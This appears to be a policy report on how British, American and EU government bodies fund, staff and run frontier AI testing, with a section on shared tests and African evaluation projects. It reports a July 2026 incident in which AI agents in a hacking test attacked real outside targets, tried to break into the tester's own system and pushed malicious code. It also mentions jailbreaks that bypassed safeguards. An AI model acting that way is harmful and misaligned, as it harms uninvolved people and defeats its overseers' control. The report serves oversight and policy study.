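A government can also get more time for evaluation by asking a developer to delay a release. In June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and delayed the wider release at the US government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI said the delay would allow safety evaluations before the public release. Asking for a delay is probably the most direct way to extend a short evaluation period, but it depends on the developer being willing to listen to that government.

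### Testing again with each release

Zero Energy also shows that a result can go out of date within about two months. OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released in late August, succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. AISI had expected no public model to finish the test in 2026.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the set, so testers cannot assume that a new model will match the last one on every task. The same model name can also refer to more than one version. Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Mythos Preview at different times, and the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

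Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. After somebody found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the company built a new system to detect such attempts and put the model back on sale on 1 July. Buyers would have learned very little about the new system from an earlier red-team result.

Re-running a test takes less work than building one, since the network and the scoring already exist. But a test can become less useful once models solve it consistently. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the two newest models solved it every time they finished a run. AISI can still use it to compare speed and cost, but no longer to tell which of those two models is better at hacking. AISI is planning a harder version with stricter isolation and two starting points, one inside the network and one outside.

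### The incident of July 2026

The AISI test in July in which agents attacked real targets, mentioned earlier, was a routine comparison of two simulated networks. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

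Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the 10 runs, out of 43 that it made in total. That 21 per cent rate is not a reliable measure of how often the model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent and the conditions were unusual. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and some later agents found and used what it had left online. AISI had also asked the developers to switch off the filters that block hacking, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

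The actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security team was not alerted to unusual data leaving a test machine until the morning of 28 July. The testers began reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because nobody had built a system to watch the test while it ran.

Several other mistakes contributed. In some runs, AISI's instructions misled the agent into treating the task as unsolvable within its limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since it assumed their training made this unnecessary. It also concedes that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved. AISI had a warning a week before the alert, when it reported the attempt to break into its own testing system.

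AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases because people were alert. A volunteer who maintained one piece of software rejected the agent's malicious code.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests for about two months. It still tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in late August, presumably without the riskiest tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it could resume most of its evaluations. By then, several AISI teams, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had made the three changes AISI promised after the incident: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how AISI designs its tests.

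AISI called this a first phase, and some tests were still on hold. It had also promised to search its past tests for similar behaviour and to arrange an independent review by METR. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI ran Zero Energy that autumn without internet access. An error in a router still gave the models more access inside the network than AISI had intended, and AISI's checks had missed the error.

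### Engineers to run the tests, and people to watch them

An institute with more than 100 technical staff made these mistakes, so a smaller one should expect to make them too. The people who write hacking tasks are busy with that work, so somebody else has to control what the agents can reach, watch them overnight and at weekends (25 July was a Saturday), and have the authority to stop a run. Somebody also has to check that each task can be solved within the rules.

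Commercial testers have had similar trouble. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and found three in which a model had reached real systems from an outside firm's test environment, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. A team would have to read about 89,000 transcripts chosen at random to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one of the three. Software therefore has to do most of the searching, and engineers have to build and maintain that software.

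The outside firm was Irregular, which ran the March study with AISI. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that in one case, the made-up company name in a test happened to match a real internet address. The model treated the target of its attack as fictional. Irregular found that the cases its customers had disclosed came from the same fault in one test scenario, which it has since fixed. The SC Media commentary recommends that buyers ask whether a testing firm can work out, months later, which runs used a faulty configuration. That requires someone with time to keep careful records of every version and setting.

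These precautions have become a condition of access. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its models and resumed them on 31 August with new rules, Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. Outside organisations that test models with weakened safeguards must now keep those models on isolated machines with no internet access by default, check the security beforehand and monitor the models throughout. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that testers must first let the model look for holes in the test environment, under close supervision, and confirm whether each task is possible. OpenAI has said it will review its procedures for outside testers, including requests for internet access, according to CyberScoop.

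A group that cannot meet such rules may get no access to the model. The rules are reasonable, but they mean a developer can now refuse a tester because it lacks engineers, not only because the developer doesn't trust it.

In October, the American centre and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for anyone who trains or tests highly capable agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. It recommends that agents reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, and that operators plant decoys to detect agents that stray. It also advises operators to attack their own monitoring before they rely on it, and to decide in advance when to shut a test down, including when the monitoring fails (The Vanguard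 USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). All of these measures require engineering work beyond what is needed to produce test results.

Safer tests can also be less realistic. AISI gave agents internet access because real attackers have it, and an agent without it may seem less capable than it is. AISI's solution is to limit that access so that an agent can fetch the tools it needs and little else. This seems the best compromise available, although it requires more engineering and leaves more room for error.

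### Can only rich institutes afford this?

If good tests need tens of millions of tokens, five-month building projects and staff to watch them, a few wealthy institutes may do all the work. Budgets already differ widely. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and the American centre's at $10 million, somewhat below IFP's figure. Most countries spend much less than either, and few civil society groups could pay for even one team like those described above.

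Falling prices help testers, who can expect to pay less to repeat last year's test on this year's models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for 61 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier. Open models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro can be cheaper still.

The newest models, however, attempt longer tasks, which use more tokens. AISI has raised its caps from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and then 100 million. In a test by the research group Epoch, in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in Zero Energy, a run of that size would cost about $2,300, and ten attempts at each of ten such tasks would cost $230,000. Token prices would have to fall very fast to bring down the cost of testing frontier models.

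Costs also depend on the subject. On the medical benchmark, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a health ministry can compare the medical advice of several chatbots for very little money. It needs a large budget only to test whether they could attack its hospitals. The result may not hold for other tests of medical skill, and McFadyen and colleagues caution that different tools might have produced larger gains. A small group can check this by running a few tasks at two or three token budgets and seeing whether the score still rises.

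Shared software reduces the work further. AISI's Inspect has been free to use since 2024, and McFadyen and colleagues used it for their main experiment, including Inspect's standard method for shortening an agent's record. Another group could therefore repeat much of the study without writing its own testing system. AISI has also released dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for isolating agents from other systems, and Transect, which helps a tester follow what an agent did. Another AISI tool, optstop, reduces the computing needed by running more attempts where results are uncertain and stopping where the estimate has settled.

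In June 2026, AISI added the Engineering Playbook, in which it published parts of the system it uses to run its own research. The following month, in Seoul, AISI demonstrated the Playbook to the other members of the Network. The Playbook may be more useful to a new institute than another benchmark, because secure test systems are hard to design from scratch and AISI has more experience with them than most.

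Institutes that use free tools still need staff to run them. AISI cannot give away its private hacking tasks without spoiling them. Institutes could share such tasks confidentially, but a fault in a shared test can affect everyone who uses it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for example, all had incidents involving Irregular's tests. A small institute that borrows a test environment from AISI still needs at least one engineer who can find what AISI missed, as AISI did with the router in Zero Energy.

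## Government bodies that built testing teams

Few governments have a team that could build a test like Zero Energy, or even borrow one safely. Britain's AISI, the American centre now called CAISI, and the European Commission's AI Office have tried to build such teams in different ways. AISI has money and testers but no legal power over developers. The AI Office has that power but a much smaller technical team. The American centre has a good technical reputation but little money and no legal power.

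### How the three began

AISI began with a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The Indian Express, Sunak later recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads. His government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million, and in November he announced at Bletchley Park that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. Early recruits included Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Others came from the intelligence agencies and universities. In February 2025 the science secretary renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected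 its work on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud.

AISI was not created by an act of Parliament and describes itself on its website as a directorate of the science department, so ministers could probably move or close it without new legislation. They have also declined to give it powers over developers. When an MP asked about statutory powers in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The government gave much the same answer that October to a question in the Lords about binding regulatory functions (Parallel Parliament). In a December debate, a speaker called for a stronger statutory remit and regretted that the government would introduce no AI bill that session (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025)). The government softened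 its position after the testing accidents of July 2026. Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that he would consider making tests before deployment compulsory if it proved helpful, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*.

The American centre also dates from 2023, when the Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and made it industry's main government contact for testing, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

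The European Commission set up its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, several months before the AI Act entered into force, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Testing is a small part of its work. The office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer, and the AI safety unit is one of six units the Commission lists.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over the developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three, which the office would normally use in order:

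- It can demand documents, such as a model's technical documentation and a summary of its training data.
- If the documents are not enough, or the office's scientific panel warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The developer has to give them access.
- If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or take it off the European market.

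The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would exceed €9 billion.

Under detailed rules drafted in March 2026, the Commission could demand a model's weights, inspect the systems the model runs on, and have any level of access that the developer gives its own staff. This roughly matches the highest access level that Charnock and colleagues described. The Commission could also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomes both provisions on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. He notes that the draft does not say how long an evaluation should last, and he wants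 the rules to cover versions of the model without safeguards.

The office used the first of its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers about safety, security and independent evaluations of their models. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Lawyers and policy staff can do much of this work, with some technical help to judge the answers. If the answers are inadequate, the next step is an evaluation, which requires testers.

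### Who would do the testing

In May 2024 the European Commission said that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office took about two years to reach that number.

| When | Staff at the AI Office |
| --- | --- |
| June 2024 (plan) | More than 140 |
| Early 2025 | About 85, including about 30 working on the AI Act |
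| May 2025 | 100 |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 |
| June 2026 | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit |

The 2025 figures come from European Business Review, Euronews (2025) and Transformer. The latest figure is from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*.

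Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit in July. The office therefore had perhaps 20 to 40 technical people to oversee the most advanced models, while AISI had more than 100. Some of the office's technical staff presumably write guidance or deal with companies, so fewer would be free to run tests.

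At the end of July, the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. That is a large increase for an office of this size, though the new staff will monitor small companies as well as frontier developers. Estimates of how many staff the office needs are much higher. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. A report by Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

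Senior posts have also been slow to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser, who advises on evaluating these models, closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* that by the end of July 2026 the post had gone to Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting, according to the same announcement.

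The office can appoint members of this panel to carry out evaluations, which is its most obvious way to make up for a shortage of staff. But few people anywhere are qualified to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer. The draft rules require the Commission to consider an expert's ties to a developer over the previous 12 months. Uuk thinks this is weaker than the practice of the EU's medicines agency, which bars experts who have worked for a drug company in the past three years. But because there are too few other candidates, he would let people come straight from developers until August 2028 if they cut their current ties. He would also bar evaluators from joining a developer for a year afterwards.

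The office would still need its own staff to decide what the experts should test, find a secure place to run the model, and judge the results.

AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. The Indian Express gave a total of roughly 100 in May 2026, which probably counts only the technical staff. AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That would put CAISI at about 80 people or fewer. IFP's cost estimates suggest that $15 million a year would pay for only about 33 people.

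The American centre is nonetheless widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, praises the rigour of the centre's work despite a precarious budget and NIST offices that are reportedly "crumbling".

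### Six, eight or ten times as much money

Published comparisons put AISI's budget at anything from six to ten times the American centre's. They disagree partly because they count different American money.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million to the centre for fiscal year 2026. The centre also received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) calls this an investment, while IFP and Transformer call it a loan. The money covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Adding half of it to the appropriation gives $15 million a year.

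| Comparison | American budget | British budget this implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer: AISI has almost six times as much | $15 million (appropriation and half the loan) | Almost $90 million |
| ABC News: the American centre has about one-eighth as much | $10 million (appropriation only) | About $80 million |
| FAS: the American centre has roughly one-tenth as much | Probably $10 million | About $100 million |

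Mint's figure of £66 million a year for AISI is about $88 million, which is almost six times $15 million and almost nine times $10 million, so the first two comparisons are roughly compatible. The loan's two years ended in September 2026, so $10 million is probably the better figure for the American centre now.

The £360 million that The Indian Express reports for AISI covers several years. The original £100 million and another £240 million that the government gave AISI in 2025 would account for most of it. Comparing this total with one year of American funding would make AISI look almost 50 times richer.

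The funding gap between AISI and the American centre is about to widen. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That sum equals 16 years of the American centre's current appropriation. If AISI spent it evenly over four years, its budget would rise from about £66 million to £96 million a year. The money was part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security (techUK's *Budget Bytes*).

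IFP calculates that the centre would get $850 million a year if Washington spent the same share of its total budget on testing as Britain does, but estimates that the centre needs about a tenth of that. Budget share is a poor guide to need because the American government is much larger than the British one, while testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

The AI Office started with €46.5 million, less than half of AISI's first £100 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations that Transformer cites. Only part of that money was available for testing, because the office also had to pay for many other duties.

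### What they tested, and who listened

AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025 (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). That total can't be compared directly with the American centre's 40-odd evaluations, because one model can be evaluated several times. The AI Office has been able to require evaluations only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge it by the number of models it has tested.

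AISI's clearest influence is on developers' safeguards. In 2025, its tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse found dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", which bypass a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. A larger exercise with the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents.

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model's abilities, risks and tests. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. This is some evidence that AISI finds more, but developers decide what goes into a card. The American centre can also test in classified settings, so some of its findings may not be publishable.

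AISI is also unusually well connected within the British government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Adam Beaumont, who became AISI's interim director in September 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. While Keir Starmer was prime minister, Leung was both his AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer. In September 2026, under Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's directors can also write directly to the prime minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell did that November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

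Beaumont mentions briefings and exercises that helped national security officials plan for new AI abilities, but he names no decision that they changed. Much of that work is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether ministers acted on AISI's advice.

The American centre's lack of influence is easier to see, because three major decisions about frontier models in 2026 were made largely without it. One was the June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the Commerce Department, which houses the centre. The centre seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the investor David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to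 work with Anthropic on restoring access. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, according to NDTV. The centre also had little influence when the administration first delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV notes that the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but left out the centre. In May, the department had removed a web page about the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

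The June order was an American decision about an American company, and AISI, despite its influence in Britain, had no say over it either. A British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Another member replied that the US government had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off foreign users (Parallel Parliament).

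### Directors, names and bills

By July 2026 the Trump administration had lost three heads of the American centre in about a year, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April. Chris Fall succeeded him and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an official who said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became acting director of the centre. The Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks, but Raman still held both jobs in November.

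AISI has also changed its name and its directors. Henry de Zoete had replaced Beaumont by September 2026, and the minister responsible for AISI now works in the Cabinet Office and a department that combines business with science. But AISI has been more stable than its legal position would suggest, keeping its chair, Ian Hogarth, and continuing to grow under three prime ministers from two parties.

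The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill to make the American centre permanent, would also rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise the $20 million a year mentioned earlier until 2032 and limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment to remove that limit but withdrew this amendment too.

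According to Transformer, the bill stops at $20 million because a House rule prevents new bills from authorising more than that ceiling, which the appropriations committee sets. The bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The bill also needed the approval of the full House and the Senate. In November, ABC News reported that the centre's funding was still $10 million a year.

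Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million a year, move the centre out of NIST, and have it license the organisations that audit models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations. By the summer, the draft had little chance in this Congress because most Democrats thought it would override too many state AI laws. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately, and the bill that went through committee calls for a study of whether to move the centre.

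IFP also recommends the EPIC Act, which would create a non-profit foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work. The centre could then get more money without waiting for Congress to increase its budget. But developers might end up helping fund the body that tests their models, and such funding would need strict limits.

### What explains the differences

Money, freedom to hire, political backing and legal power could each explain why these bodies turned out so differently.

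| | AISI | American centre | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | About £66 million a year, and rising | $10 million to $15 million a year | €46.5 million at the start, for all its work |
| Hiring | Most nationalities, with pay above the civil service scale | Some posts for citizens only, with capped pay | EU citizens only, with rigid pay scales |
| Political backing | Three successive prime ministers | Weak, with frequent changes of director | Support in the Commission, hostility in Washington |
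| Legal power over developers | None | None | Documents, access and fines |
| Technical staff for frontier models | More than 100 | Fewer than AISI | Perhaps 20 to 40 |

Legal power is the easiest of the four to assess. AISI built its team without any, so a government can start without a law. The AI Office had a law to enforce and still took two years to reach the size planned for its opening, so a law alone does not fill posts. A law may even slow a testing team's growth, because the office enforcing it also needs lawyers and policy staff. Speaking to Transformer, Uuk similarly suggested that many people at AISI can work on advanced models full-time because they have no regulations to administer.

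The office's legal powers could be of some use even before it has many testers. Shortly before those powers took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily told the Commission about their July incidents, which they had not yet made public. They might have done so anyway, but a company that could face a large fine has good reason to keep the regulator informed. Developers may also commission better outside tests if they know the office can ask for the results. Without many testers, though, the office would have trouble checking what developers told it.

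AISI has the largest budget and the largest team, which suggests that funding helps explain team size. But funding can't be the whole explanation in Brussels, where the Commission was slow to fill posts it had planned. Some applicants waited months for an answer and took other jobs. Higher salaries might have kept some of them, so the effects of limited funding and slow hiring are hard to separate.

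AISI probably benefited from being able to hire people whom the AI Office has to turn away because of their nationality. At least two people had left the AI Office for AISI by autumn 2025. Friederike Grosse-Holz, an early recruit to the AI Office's safety unit, had come from AISI. These moves are too few to show much about either employer.

Political backing is the hardest factor to judge, because in Britain it arrived together with everything else. Within a few months, Sunak gave AISI its first £100 million, freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy and took a personal interest in it. We can't tell from this one case how AISI would have done with the money but without the prime minister's support, and comparing it with the American centre doesn't help, because that centre has lacked both. Political backing may have helped AISI produce useful tests, but ministers may also back it now because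 its tests have been useful.

The American case suggests that a body can have excellent testers and still have little influence, because the people who make decisions can leave it out. More money alone might not change that.

Future changes may make it easier to tell these explanations apart. If Congress gave the centre $100 million a year but kept the same pay and citizenship rules, filling the posts quickly would suggest that money had been the main obstacle, while empty posts would suggest that the rules had been. In Brussels, it will matter how many of the 38 new people can run a test.

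### Close to power

In November 2026, ABC News, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials at the American centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people welcomed the idea because working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics feared that the White House would change or bury findings that the technology industry disliked. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do this kind of work.

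AISI is the best evidence for the first view. Its staff advise the prime minister, and its budget keeps growing. A tester who can explain a result directly to a prime minister is also more likely to be understood than one whose report passes through several layers of officials.

The critics' evidence comes mainly from before the new arrangement. The centre still answered to NIST and the Commerce Department when Burns was removed in April and when it stopped publishing reports in June. Its place in a technical agency some distance from the president did not protect it from political control, and it lacked the influence that closeness might have brought. Reporting more directly to the White House could therefore improve its position a little, even if this does nothing for its independence.

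AISI's closeness to government has probably had drawbacks as well. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, criticised AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory in its February 2025 *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It saw the partnership as a turn towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, which carries serious risks of its own. An institute that helps the armed forces use AI models may find it harder to warn against them. AISI has also been quicker to reach the prime minister than Parliament, judging by Byrne's complaint about the delay in meeting his committee.

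The AI Office faces political pressure from abroad because it is part of the Commission, which also has to deal with Washington on trade. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A commissioner might therefore hesitate to fine an American developer even if the office's testers had found a clear breach. Researchers and campaigners have still urged the Commission to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve".

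Testers can advise political leaders without being under their control if they have some protection. A law that makes the American centre permanent would stop a president from closing it, but the law would also have to limit the grounds for dismissal to stop a president from dismissing a director after four days. AISI has no such protection either, and relies on each new prime minister to find it useful.

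## Who controls a shared test

Most governments have far smaller budgets than AISI, so they are most likely to start frontier testing by joining a test that several countries share. The Network of ten government institutes has published three joint tests. A country can contribute to one of these tests and still have no say in what the test measures, never run a model, and be unable to repeat the work a year later.

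To separate taking part in a test from controlling it, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examine four things:

- Power: who decides what to test, and who controls the resources the test runs on?
- Access: on what terms can the evaluator use those resources, and for how long?
- Adequacy: is the test rigorous enough, and does it suit the place it is supposed to inform?
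- Independence: can the evaluator choose what to test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval?

Power over a shared test can be divided into design authority, which covers the choice of harms, tasks, measures and scoring, and infrastructure authority, which covers the computing, data, funding and access to models. An evaluator can also hold limited design authority by supplying tasks or translations under rules somebody else set. Being named as a co-author doesn't show that an institute is independent, because it can get credit for a test it could not have run itself.

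An evaluator may hold both kinds of authority, one or neither, which gives four arrangements:

- In extractive collaboration, the evaluator has little or no authority of either kind. Hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans from 120 patients for a study led from Barcelona, where the Spanish team designed the method and did all the analysis.
- In dependent innovation, the evaluator designs the test but relies on others to run it. Masakhane, an African research community, built AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, and ran it on temporary credits from Google and OpenAI.
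- In constrained independence, the evaluator designs the test and controls at least part of what it runs on, but has few resources. The South African company Lelapa AI trained and tested its own small language model on eight chips, using free credits from Microsoft.
- In execution without design, the evaluator runs tests that others designed. The EU's AI Office did this when it ran hacking tests in the Network's 2025 exercise on agents.

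### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues applied these ideas to African projects carried out between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories, found more than 200 sources, examined 47 in detail, and kept 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough public documentation to answer at least two of the four questions. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

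| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of the African participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunbird AI, Uganda (speech recognition) | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti, South Africa (the mood of tweets in five languages) | African-led | African-led | High |
| Lelapa AI, South Africa (a small language model) | African-led | Partial | Partial |
| AfroBench, IrokoBench and Uhura (benchmarks in African languages) | African-led | External | Partial |
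| Kenya's part in the Network's agent test | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Kenya's part in the Network's language test | External | External | None |
| Two medical studies led from Spain and the United States | External | External | Not assessed |
| Two reviews of published work, from Kenya and Rwanda | African-led | None used | Of their own analysis only |

The main finding is that design authority alone never gave a project more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The definitions may explain nearly all of the finding. An evaluator has "partial" independence if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone can withdraw, which is almost exactly the position of a team with design authority alone. Such a team could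 not have scored higher, though it could have scored lower if, for instance, a company had stopped it from publishing.

The sample is also very small. Only three projects, AfroBench, IrokoBench and Uhura, ran models with design authority but no infrastructure authority, and their coding is open to question. Under Adan and colleagues' rule, credits from a provider give an evaluator partial control of infrastructure. They applied this rule to Lelapa, which had credits from Microsoft, but coded the three projects as having no control although they also used credits. Lelapa owned the model it was testing, which may explain the difference. If the three projects had partial control too, the only evidence left for the finding about design authority alone would be the two reviews, which ran no models.

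All 12 projects relied on resources that ran out when the project ended, and IrokoBench had to combine five short-term sources. None of the company programmes that supplied credits renewed them automatically or published its rules on what researchers could report. No project documented access to a closed model's internals or to an unreleased version. African researchers could therefore find a problem with such a model only after people were using it.

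Expensive hardware was not always the obstacle. The Barcelona study used a single consumer graphics card, so a lack of expertise and authority, more than a lack of computing, kept the African hospitals from leading it. A foundation's grant paid for the about 20 hours of processor time Sunbird used. The SAfriSenti team had no dedicated funding and used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

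Sunbird and SAfriSenti used models they had trained or adapted themselves, so neither needed a frontier developer's permission. A government that wants to test a frontier model would be in a position closer to Uhura's. Uhura's team tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services, and either company could have ended that access. OpenAI also gave the team free credits, and several of Uhura's co-authors worked for OpenAI.

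### Who did what in the joint tests

If a lack of money alone explained this pattern, it should disappear among richer countries. To check this, Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the Network's three joint tests. The report on the first test, a pilot, names only the three institutes that led it.

| Institute | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
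| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Co-led, ran models | Led the language part, ran its main tests | Led the part on fraud and data leaks, ran its main tests |
| United Kingdom | Co-led, ran models | Led the hacking part, ran its tests | Led the hacking part, ran its tests |
| United States | Co-led, ran models | Commented on the hacking analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not recorded | Co-led the language part, ran its own tests | Translated, annotated and analysed |
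| Australia | Not recorded | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran hacking tests, proposed extra measures |
| France | Not recorded | Supplied a hacking benchmark, annotated French | Supplied tasks, ran its own variations |
| South Korea | Not recorded | Translated, annotated and analysed | Ran its own variations |
| EU AI Office | Not recorded | Commented on the hacking analysis | Ran hacking tests |
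| Canada | Not recorded | Translated, annotated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi | Did the same for Farsi, analysed hacking records |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Annotated and analysed Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks, worked on Kiswahili, analysed hacking records |

In the language test, Singapore ran two open-weight models on more than 6,000 translated prompts. It used its own testing platform, Moonshot (no relation to the Chinese developer), and wrote both the guide for human annotators and the tool that calculated the scores. The participating institutes had discussed which harms to cover, but Singapore turned the discussions into a working test. Kenya's staff then judged the models' answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) and wrote that part of the analysis.

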